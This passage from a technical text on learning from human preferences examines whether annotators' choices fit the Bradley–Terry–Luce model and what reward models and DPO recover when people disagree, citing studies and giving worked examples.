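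The researchers chose these conditions to match the theory, so the experiments show that both outcomes are possible but not which is more common. Shi and colleagues also cite larger experiments by other groups, including two in which reinforcement learning did better than DPO, one with a good reward model and one with a perfect reward. They suggest that DPO won in Rafailov and colleagues' tests partly because the reward model there was weak. On this evidence, a developer with a strong reward model has a reason to use it, while DPO is a sensible choice when the reward model would be poor or reinforcement learning would be too expensive.

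Developers can also use both DPO and reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI reports training Tülu 3 405B (January 2025) and its Olmo 3 models (November 2025) in the same three stages: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Meta described a different order when it announced Llama 4 in April 2025: light supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then light DPO to fix remaining problems with response quality.

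## Do human judgements of text fit the Bradley–Terry–Luce model?

Reward models and DPO both rely on the BTL model. It assumes that people's preferences between texts are transitive, that the odds between two responses do not depend on which other responses are available, that ties do not occur, that every comparison is equally noisy, and that choice probabilities follow a logistic curve. Testing these assumptions directly would require many people to compare the same responses, but preference datasets rarely contain such repeated comparisons. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the public website Chatbot Arena, where the scores describe language models across many prompts, not single responses.

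### Cycles within one person

Weak transitivity means that if a person usually prefers A to B and B to C, they also usually prefer A to C. The BTL model requires more, because the triangle condition fixes how often A must beat C. A cycle therefore contradicts the model, but preferences without cycles can also violate it.

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) deliberately produced cycles in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He offered people pairs drawn from five gambles. The first paid \$5.00 with a probability of 7/24, the next \$4.75 with a probability of 8/24, and so on down to \$4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Participants saw the probabilities as slices of a wheel. Many ignored the slight difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and took the larger prize, but took the better chance when choosing between the first and the last, where the difference was obvious. Tversky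 had selected participants who had already shown signs of this pattern, so his results do not indicate how common it is.

An annotator could do the same with text by choosing the better-written of two responses when they are about equally accurate, but the more accurate one when the difference in accuracy is large. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that most data like Tversky's also fit a person whose preferences are transitive at every moment but change over time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly argues that language models' repeated choices can form cycles because they mix several consistent orderings.

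*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking text annotators by looking for cycles in their choices, which avoids asking them the same question twice. The check assumes that an annotator always applies the same criteria. If the instructions are vague, an annotator may judge one pair by grammar and the next by content, and a cycle is then weak evidence of carelessness.

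### Cycles from consistent people

Pooling annotators' choices can create a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle, even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Annotators who each rank the responses consistently cannot produce a stronger three-way cycle than this. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the three probabilities can add up to at most 2. If each response beat the next 70% of the time, they would add up to 2.1, so some annotators would have to have intransitive preferences.

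Under the BTL model, the log odds around the cycle should add up to zero, but here they add up to

$$\ln 2 + \ln 2 + \ln 2 = 3 \ln 2 \approx 2.08.$$

All three responses win half of their comparisons overall, so they get equal scores and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.693 per comparison. A predictor that knew the true probabilities would have a loss of 0.637 and would pick the preferred response 67% of the time.

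Cycles among majorities can also arise by chance. If three annotators each rank three responses at random, their majorities form a cycle once in 18 cases. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so we would expect between six and seven cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The proof also covers rankings drawn from the Plackett–Luce model, whose pairwise probabilities satisfy the BTL model exactly. A cycle in the votes of a small panel is therefore not evidence against the model.

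*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found some cycles among 20 language models in early Arena data, although the overall order mostly matched the site's ratings. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether chance could explain such cycles, using 15,001 Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. He split the observed log odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the BTL model was true. Chance alone would produce a share this large less than 1% of the time.

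The violation was real but small. The best scores lost 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 after a correction for sampling noise, whereas the two-thirds cycle above would lose 0.082 bits. The evidence for a violation was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side instead of dropping them. Arena votes combine many people and prompts, so we cannot tell from them whether the cycles come from individuals or from pooling. The averaging may also hide larger cycles among responses to a single prompt.

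### How much people agree

In the datasets described earlier, two annotators, or an annotator and a researcher, agreed on 63% to 77% of pairs. These rates are hard to compare because they depend on both who judged the pairs and how different the responses were.

People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied preferences about how chatbots use what they remember of a user. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it only slightly better.

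If a person picks their usual favourite with probability $p$ each time, they make the same choice twice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 68% when $p$ is 80%. Two people with identical tastes and this much inconsistency would also agree on only 68% of pairs, so agreement rates alone do not show whether people have different tastes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted annotators' disagreements in two preference datasets by cause. Many came from unclear prompts, the style of the responses or whether the chatbot should have refused, rather than from annotators' mistakes. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course, gives an example with no right answer, in which two chatbots wrote poems about an optimistic goldfish, one in regular rhyming couplets and one in looser verse. A single score also has to combine honesty, tone, length and format, which people may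 weigh differently.

### Unequal noise and limited attention

The BTL model assumes that the same reward gap produces the same choice probability for every judge. Xing examined this with an existing dataset in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The true difference was known in every trial, and the slope relating it to the log odds of a correct choice ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants, a factor of six. The task involved no text, but people who judge long answers may well differ in care and ability too.

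The pooled choices of such people do not fit the BTL model, even if everyone agrees on the ranking. Suppose half of the annotators have a slope of 0.45 and half a slope of 2.70, and A is one unit better than B, which is one unit better than C. Together they prefer A to B 77% of the time, and B to C equally often. From these rates, the model predicts that they prefer A to C 92% of the time, but they do so only 85% of the time.

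Noise can also differ between pairs, so a small fitted gap can mean either that two responses are nearly equal or that an important difference is hard to notice. Xing shows that confusing these two cases can put responses in the wrong order. Suppose A is the best response, B the second best and C the worst. B and C are worded alike, so C's error is easy to notice next to B, but A's advantages are hard to see because its form is so different.

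| Comparison | True preference rate | BTL prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right about every pair. But B wins 64% of its comparisons overall and A only 60%, so the fitted scores put B above A, at about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. More votes of the same kind would not correct the order.

Response times might help distinguish a near-tie from a hidden difference. In the task with bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time carried some information about the size of the difference, whereas a single choice carried almost none.

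Position and attention can also shift choices. People in the same task tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer. One extra second of looking was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing that bar, although people may also look longer at what they already intend to choose. For text, suppose the true gap between two responses is 1 in log odds, and appearing first adds 0.5 to a response's log odds. Annotators would then pick the better response 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. Randomising the order gives an average of 72%, which implies a gap of 0.94. Random order prevents position from favouring either response, but it slightly understates the gap. Adding a term for position to the model would remove this error too.

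### Similar options

As in the earlier example of the corrected typing error, choices between near-copies can be more one-sided than the scores imply. Language models come in families of near-copies, which Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used to test the model on 1.8 million Arena votes. They fitted

$$\ln \frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j),$$

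where $s_i$ is a language model's score and $k_{ij}$ is a multiplier for the relation between the two models. They set $k$ to 1 for unrelated models. If the BTL model held, it would also be 1 for related ones.

| Relation between the two models | Multiplier, votes from 2023–24 | Multiplier, votes from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
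| Same developer, different generation | 1.12 | 1.17 |

For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive comparisons, but their results against other models implied it would win 60.3%. The newer dataset was much smaller, so its individual multipliers are uncertain, though together they also contradict the BTL model. The more similar the wording of two models' answers, the more decisive the votes tended to be. Correcting for this effect hardly changed the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models.

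Reward models usually learn from two responses by the same language model, which are near-copies in this sense. Bakshi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. For two summaries by one model, the multiplier was 1.17 in the full data, but 1.02 in the training part and 1.08 in the validation part when they fitted these separately. More similar summaries also received less decisive judgements rather than more decisive ones. They call the result inconclusive.

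Under Luce's axiom, showing a third response should also not change the odds between the other two. This matters when annotators rank several responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT. In the PRISM dataset, 1,396 people rated two to four answers shown together. Bakshi and colleagues found a clear violation for only one pair of near-copies, Claude 2.0 and 2.1. The odds that people preferred another model's answer to one of theirs were about 1.5 times as high when the other near-copy's answer was also shown.

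### The logistic curve

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test of whether any set of scores fits the data, given a particular curve. They applied it to the Arena models with the most votes, using the logistic curve and Thurstone's normal curve. They split the data at random many times and compared the misfit in each split with a threshold it would exceed 5% of the time if the model were true. The misfit exceeded the threshold in about 10% of the splits with few language models, and in about 60% with 21.

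Both curves failed on the larger set, so replacing one with the other would not solve the problem. Both models assume that each option has a single score, and a larger set gives more opportunities to violate that assumption. Makur and Singh also treated "A shown first" and "B shown first" as separate comparisons, so position effects could explain part of the misfit. Bai and colleagues found good calibration, which is compatible with these results because it is an average over many pairs.

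### Ties

Lambert describes two common scales for collecting preferences. One has five points, with "about the same" in the middle. The other, which Anthropic used for its early assistant, has eight points and no middle, so annotators must favour one response. People often call a tie when they can, as they did in 31% of the Arena comparisons that Xing started from.

The BTL model gives ties a probability of zero. Developers can drop ties from the data, but this exaggerates some gaps between scores. Suppose 80 of 100 people call A and B equal, 18 prefer A and 2 prefer B. Without the ties, the gap is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, the same as if 90 people had preferred A and 10 had preferred B.

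A model that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970 keeps the ties. With a gap of $d$ between the scores, the three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

$$\text{first wins} : \text{tie} : \text{second wins} \;=\; e^{d/2} : \nu : e^{-d/2},$$

where $\nu$ sets how readily people call a tie. If $\nu = 1.08$, people call a tie 35% of the time when the scores are equal. At a gap of 2, the first response wins 65% of the time, ties 26% and loses 9%. The odds of winning against losing are still $e^d$, as in the BTL model. Counting each tie as half a win would instead suggest a gap of 1.28.

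In the Arena votes, related models tied more often than unrelated ones, even though decisive votes between them were more one-sided. Versions of the same model tied in 44% of comparisons, and unrelated models in 35%. Bakshi and colleagues let the tie rate and the multiplier depend on how the models were related, which reduced the prediction loss by only about 0.1%. Nearly all of this improvement came from the tie rate.

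### What fitting returns when the model is false

A reward model produces scores whether or not the BTL model holds. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the usual loss is the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\;\big\|\;\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))\big)\Big].$$

Here $p$ is the true probability of the choice, and the average weights each pair by its frequency in the data. The KL divergence compares the true and predicted probabilities of the two possible choices. With enough data, fitting therefore finds the BTL model closest to people's choices, and the pairs they compared most often have the most influence.

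In the two-thirds cycle, this influence can determine the ranking. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and 10% are between each of the other two pairs, the fitted model predicts that A beats B 64% of the time, close to the true two thirds. It also predicts that A beats C and that C beats B, each 57% of the time, although two thirds of people prefer C to A and two thirds prefer B to C. The ranking is A, C, B. If most comparisons had been between B and C, the same annotators would have produced the ranking B, A, C.

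Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition for an exact fit. For a prompt $x$, let $q_x(y, y')$ be the probability that a record in the dataset has $y$ as the winner and $y'$ as the loser. Some scores fit exactly if and only if we can give every response a positive number $a_x(y)$ such that

$$\frac{q_x(y, y')}{q_x(y', y)} = \frac{a_x(y)}{a_x(y')}$$

for every pair in the data. These numbers play the part of the strengths in the original BTL formula. The condition always holds if, for each prompt, the winner and the loser come independently from two fixed sources, $p_+$ and $p_-$. The score is then $\ln (p_+/p_-)$. Conversely, any preferences that fit the BTL model could have come from two such sources.

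Developers can create data like this by always labelling a strong model's response as the winner and a weak model's as the loser. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model can fit such data exactly without its scores measuring quality. Suppose the strong model writes lists 60% of the time and the weak one 20% of the time, and they differ in nothing else. Lists then score $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and prose $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model correctly predicts that a list wins 86% of the comparisons between a list and prose, although nobody has judged lists to be better.

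### Errors that a better text representation cannot remove

A reward model can also fail because its internal representation of the text misses a difference that matters to people. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate this error from the error of using a single score. Let $\bar p$ be the true share of annotators who prefer one response to another. Let $\tilde p$ be the average of these shares over all pairs that look the same to the reward model. The loss exceeds its lowest possible value by exactly

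$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta))\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. The first term measures what the representation hides. The second measures how far the preferences that remain visible are from fitting the scores.

In the two-thirds cycle, suppose the representation records only one feature, which A and C have and B lacks. A and C then look identical. People prefer A to B two thirds of the time and C to B one third of the time, which averages to an even choice. Equal scores fit this average perfectly, so all the error is in the first term. Adding a second feature that distinguishes A from C reduces the first term to zero. The representation now captures the full cycle, which no scores can fit exactly. The reward model still predicts 50% for every pair, so the same amount of error is now in the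 second term.

Dong and colleagues tested this on artificial data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations. As they made the representation more detailed, the first term fell and the second rose, for both reward models and DPO. The joke and sushi data came from individual ratings and rankings, so any cycles in those data came from pooling different people's preferences, not from inconsistent individuals.

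The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The increase beyond that level must come from something other than the trade-off itself, such as limited data, incomplete fitting or restrictions on the scores. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, extra features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because a reward model can ignore them. A developer should therefore not make a representation cruder just to hide cycles, but should not expect a larger network to remove them either.

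### Repairs that keep a score

Since strong preferences are more repeatable than weak ones, developers can ask annotators how much better a response is and use the answer in training. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), who built Meta's Llama 2 chat models, added a margin $m$ to the usual loss:

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-) - m\big).$$

The margin was larger when the annotator called the preferred response significantly better and zero when the difference was negligible. Adding it made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, mainly on pairs with a clear difference. However, the fitted difference in reward between two responses no longer equals the log odds that an annotator prefers one to the other. If 75% of annotators prefer A, the rest prefer B, and every comparison has a margin of 1, the fitted difference is 1.78 instead of 1.10. Reinforcement learning would then favour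 A more strongly at the same KL penalty.

Developers can allow for differences in care between annotators by multiplying the reward gap by a separate number for each annotator. Bakshi and colleagues did this in their analysis of summaries, as a control rather than to test whether it improves a reward model. The method needs enough choices from each annotator on pairs whose scores also draw on other annotators' choices. It cannot correct for an error that all annotators overlook, because developers can estimate only the product of the multiplier and the gap from choices.

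*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The probability that one response beats another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first is higher than one drawn for the second. The BTL model is the special case in which ratings are continuous and follow Gumbel distributions of the same shape. A wide distribution can express uncertainty, and one with two peaks can represent a split among annotators.

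The paper compares its 32-billion-parameter version with several other reward models, including an ordinary BTL model with 27 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Distribution over ratings | BTL score |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 91.3 | 81.7 |
| RMB | 75.6 | 57.9 |
| PPE Correctness | 66.1 | 66.7 |
| PPE Preference | 63.9 | 68.3 |

The new model did much better on two benchmarks but worse on PPE Preference, which measures how well a reward model predicts people's choices. The new model and the one it was compared with also started from different language models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distributions.

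Distributions of ratings can represent a cycle of preferences. If A's rating is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each five times in nine. But all three ratings average 5, so a developer who uses the average as the reward in reinforcement learning gives A, B and C the same reward, which doesn't reflect the cycle.

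## What do the scores stand for when people disagree?

A reward model has no information about the person who compared the responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied or a lapse of attention.

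They imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college, using its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

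A single score has to combine both groups' preferences. Developers rarely choose the rule for combining them, so the loss function determines it.

### Average win rates

Under ideal conditions, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the average probability that people prefer it to another response from the comparison set. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted an equivalent voting rule in eighteenth-century France.

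Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for RLHF, but the mathematics is much older. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the key equation to Zermelo's 1929 paper on chess. Several others, including Bradley and Terry, rediscovered it. They all assumed that choices followed the BTL model, whereas the modern result also covers choices that do not.

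The proof is short. Suppose people compare every pair of responses equally often, and let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share who prefer $y$ to $z$. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

The predicted number of wins for each response therefore equals its actual number. Adding one half to both sides, as if $y$ had also tied with itself, turns the left side into $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$ is the same function for every response. Since $f$ always increases with $t$, a response with more wins must have a higher score.

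The result assumes unlimited data, a separate adjustable score for each response, and a loss with a finite minimum, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees. It also assumes that all pairs are equally common, or that both responses in a pair are independent draws from the same source. In the second case, common responses count for more in the average. Other ways of choosing pairs can change the ranking, as in the earlier two-thirds cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this sensitivity as a key limitation of RLHF.

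Suppose 55% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Place for the 55% | Place for the 45% | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | Last | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | Second | First | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | Last | Second | 0.225 | −0.99 |

Response A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers B to C. The fitted model predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability, the ideal policy at $\beta = 1$ produces B 55% of the time and A 33%. At $\beta = 0.1$, it produces B more than 99% of the time.

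Without C, A would have the higher score. The order of A and B therefore depends on a third response that nobody likes best.

If developers took a majority vote on each pair before fitting, A would win both of its contests and come first. The Copeland rule ranks responses this way, by the number of majority contests they win.

### Compromise and its costs

A response's Borda score is also its average place in people's rankings, measured as the share of other responses each person ranks below it. In the example, 55% of people put B above half of the other responses and 45% put it above all of them, so its score is $0.55 \times 0.5 + 0.45 \times 1 = 0.725$. A response scores well if most people rank it fairly high, even if few rank it first.

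Halpern and colleagues describe such a winner as a consensus or compromise response that no group strongly objects to. They also give the classic criticism that the rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) calls it counterintuitive that a colour can win when three out of five people prefer another colour to all the rest.

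Whether B should beat A depends on how much people care, which the rankings don't show. If the 55% barely distinguish between A and B while the other 45% find A offensive, B is the better choice. If the 55% badly need what only A provides and the others are nearly indifferent, A is better. Favouring the compromise seems a reasonable default for a chatbot that must give everyone the same answer, but it doesn't protect a minority with a great deal at stake. In the Pell Grant example, both the Borda rule and majority voting favour leaving the grant out.

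Siththaranjan and colleagues identify a case in which the fitted order matches the order of average utilities. In this case, each person's utility for a response differs from the average by an independent random amount. This amount has the same distribution for every response, and the distribution meets a mild further condition. The two orders can differ when some responses divide people more than others, even if the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair.

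#### Misreporting

The Borda rule can also reward people for lying. If A's supporters all claimed to prefer C to B, the Borda scores would become 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B, and A would come first. About two thirds of them would have to lie for A to come first.

People can gain from a false answer only if they have a rough idea of how others will choose, so misreporting is more of a concern with an organised group than with a contractor judging isolated pairs. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that contributors who understand the rule could also influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide. One proposed defence is the Median-of-MLEs, a reward-learning method designed by Kleine Buening and colleagues. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), they describe it as approximately strategyproof,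 meaning that people can gain little by misreporting their preferences.

### One label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They prove that if each pair has only one label, as is common in practice, a response that a majority prefers over each alternative gets the highest fitted score. If the majority preferences also form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it.

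The two results concern different majorities, so they do not conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues start from the share of a whole population that prefers each response. Xiao and colleagues start from the recorded labels, so when a pair has only one label, the "majority" is one person.

Suppose we pick a new person at random to label each of the three pairs in the example. A wins both of its comparisons 30% of the time, and B wins both of its own 45% of the time. In the remaining 25%, the labels form a cycle and the three scores are equal. The scores always follow the recorded labels, but B still comes first more often than A, although most people prefer A. On average, A wins 1.1 comparisons, B 1.45 and C 0.45, which again gives the Borda order. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts with one label each will tend towards these averages, so the Borda result probably better describes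 what it learns about a population.

When several people have judged each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the majority vote before fitting the scores, which guarantees that the scores match the recorded majorities. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers already do this to remove noise. However, a small panel often votes against the option that a narrow majority of people prefer. If about 55% of people prefer A to B, the majority of a random panel of three will choose A only 57% of the time. Voting first also gives a 51% majority the same weight as a 99% majority.

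### When everyone agrees and the score does not

If each response has its own adjustable score and everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred one always scores higher. But a real reward model computes its scores from shared parameters, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee can fail, even when every annotator has compared every pair. Their theorem covers reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features and are trained with the usual loss or one of a broad class of other convex losses.

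A small example based on their construction shows how this happens. Suppose responses differ only in length and warmth. Sixty per cent of people value both equally and judge a response by their sum. The other 40% want short responses and do not care about warmth.

| Response | Length | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.606 |
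| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.329 |
| B′ | 0.99 | 1.02 | 2.01 | −0.99 | 0.327 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers B′ to B. The 60% like its extra warmth enough to accept that it is slightly shorter, and the other 40% prefer it shorter. But the fitted model gives B′ the lower score. In every other pair, 60% of people choose the longer response, so the model explains most of the choices by length and gives warmth little weight. B and B′ are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order hardly increases the loss.

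The mistake is trivial between B and B′, but the same weights also apply to new responses. A response with length 0 and warmth 3 would score only 0.16, about half of B's score, even though everyone would prefer it to B by a clear margin.

A more flexible reward model does not always remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimous preferences can still be reversed when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Their counterexample uses 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and a suitable limit on the size of the parameters.

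They also show how better data could help. When scores are weighted sums of features, and under some further assumptions, the fitted scores agree with every unanimous preference if the feature differences between compared responses are all the same size and point equally often in every direction. In the example, this would mean including pairs where one response is much warmer and the other is longer. Even then, the scores can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

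Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It chooses among the rankings that the reward model can represent, respects unanimous preferences, and reproduces the majority ranking whenever the model can represent it. They also prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, no rule that uses only the majority winner of each pair can always respect unanimous preferences.

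These theorems show that reversals can happen, but not how often they do in trained reward models. Perfect agreement is also rare among large groups of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that their results matter more when a developer replaces the annotators with a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement among three principles is common, and a reward model should not give the higher score to a response that is worse by all three.

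### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give many slightly different versions of the same answer. Including a near-copy in the comparison set adds almost no information about what people want, but it can change the scores because a Borda score is an average over the responses in that set.

In the two-thirds cycle, A, B and C have equal scores. Adding a paraphrase of C that people like exactly as much as C changes the scores, although nobody's preferences have changed. B usually beats both versions of C and A usually loses to both, so the fitted scores become 0.17 for B, 0 for each version of C and −0.17 for A.

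Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method has this weakness and propose a weighted loss to correct it. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts are close together. Each response's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights:

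$$-\sum_{y \neq y'} w(y)\, w(y')\, P(y \succ y') \ln \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_y w(y)\, r(y)^2.$$

The last term keeps the scores finite. If A, B and C each account for a third of the space, C and its paraphrase share C's third, so each of those two has a weight of one sixth. All the scores are then equal again.

With these weights, adding a close enough copy of a response changes the existing scores by as little as we like, and the copy gets almost the same score as the original. The proof assumes that people's preferences change gradually between similar responses and that the data reflect the population's true choice rates. In a case study, language models wrote answers to one prompt and acted as annotators. Adding near-copies changed the scores from the standard loss much more than those from the weighted loss.

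The correction depends on how developers measure similarity. Two medical answers may differ only in one digit of a dose, and a representation that treats them as near-copies would give too little weight to an important difference.

### Strength of preference

Procaccia and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover people's average rewards from pooled choices, even with only two people, two responses and unlimited data. Suppose 60% of choices favour A over B. Everyone might have the same reward gap of 0.41 in A's favour, or three quarters of people might have a gap of 1.39 in A's favour and the rest a gap of 10 in B's favour. In the second case, the average gap is 1.46 in B's favour. If the minority's gap were 20, the average would be 3.96 in B's favour, but the share of choices would hardly change, because the minority already choose B almost every time.

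*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that every response is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, to limit how much a few people can affect the average. A person chooses $y$ over $z$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa\,(u(y) - u(z))\big)$, where $u(y)$ is how much $y$ is worth to them and $\kappa$ measures how reliably people choose what they value more. At $\kappa = 5$, people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of cases.

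They measure a method by its distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is about 2.5 at $\kappa = 5$. In the worst case, then, people get only about 40% of the average utility they could have had.

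To see why, suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from B, while the other 80% get 0.1 from B and 0 from A. A's average utility is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. But at $\kappa = 5$, people choose A and B almost equally often, because many weak preferences balance a few strong ones. With only these two responses, a developer could limit the loss by producing each half the time. If there were a hundred responses like B and one like A, every pairwise choice would be nearly even, and picking a response at random would almost always miss A.

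The bound gets worse as people choose more reliably. When $\kappa$ is small, the probability of a choice changes almost linearly with the difference in utility, so the shares of choices reflect how strongly people prefer one option. When $\kappa$ is large, moderate and strong preferences both lead to near-certain choices.

Without a KL limit, RLHF amounts to choosing the response with the highest Borda score. Its worst-case distortion is then at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large, and at most of the order of $\kappa^2$. If the policy must stay within a given KL divergence of the reference model, the worst case grows at least exponentially with $\kappa$. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, distortion can be unbounded. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. Training that treats the choices as a game between policies achieves the best possible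 guarantee.

These are worst cases over all possible populations, and they rest on the assumption that we can add up and compare different people's utilities. They don't measure how much welfare is lost with a typical chatbot, but they do show that more comparisons of the same kind cannot remove the uncertainty.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own reply is to learn a range of possible scores for each response, which they call distributional preference learning. In one version, the reward model returns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. The loss for a pair is

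$$-\ln \Phi\!\left( \frac{\mu(y^+) - \mu(y^-)}{\sqrt{s(y^+)^2 + s(y^-)^2}} \right),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that a score drawn for the preferred response exceeds one drawn for the other. A second version learns a probability for each of several fixed score levels. In both, a wide distribution indicates that hidden context affects judgements of the response. It does not show whether people disagree or simply find the response hard to judge.

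They tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness choices. The combined data do not record which criterion applied to a pair, so the criterion is hidden context. They estimated how much of the variation in scores the text explains. For the version that predicts a mean and a standard deviation, this share was 89% on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and 53% on the combination. The lower share on the combined data shows that the method detected the mixture without any labels for the two criteria.

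The researchers then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they compared the scores of a harmful response and a safe one. A cautious developer can judge each response by a low point of its score distribution instead of the mean. The researchers used the first percentile, the value that only 1% of the distribution lies below.

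| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, using the first percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
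| Fixed levels, using the first percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Harmful responses to these prompts are often helpful in a narrow sense, so the two criteria conflict and the distribution of scores is wide. In an invented example, the harmful response has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while the safe one has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The harmful response has the higher mean but the lower first percentile, at −2.5 compared with 0.03.

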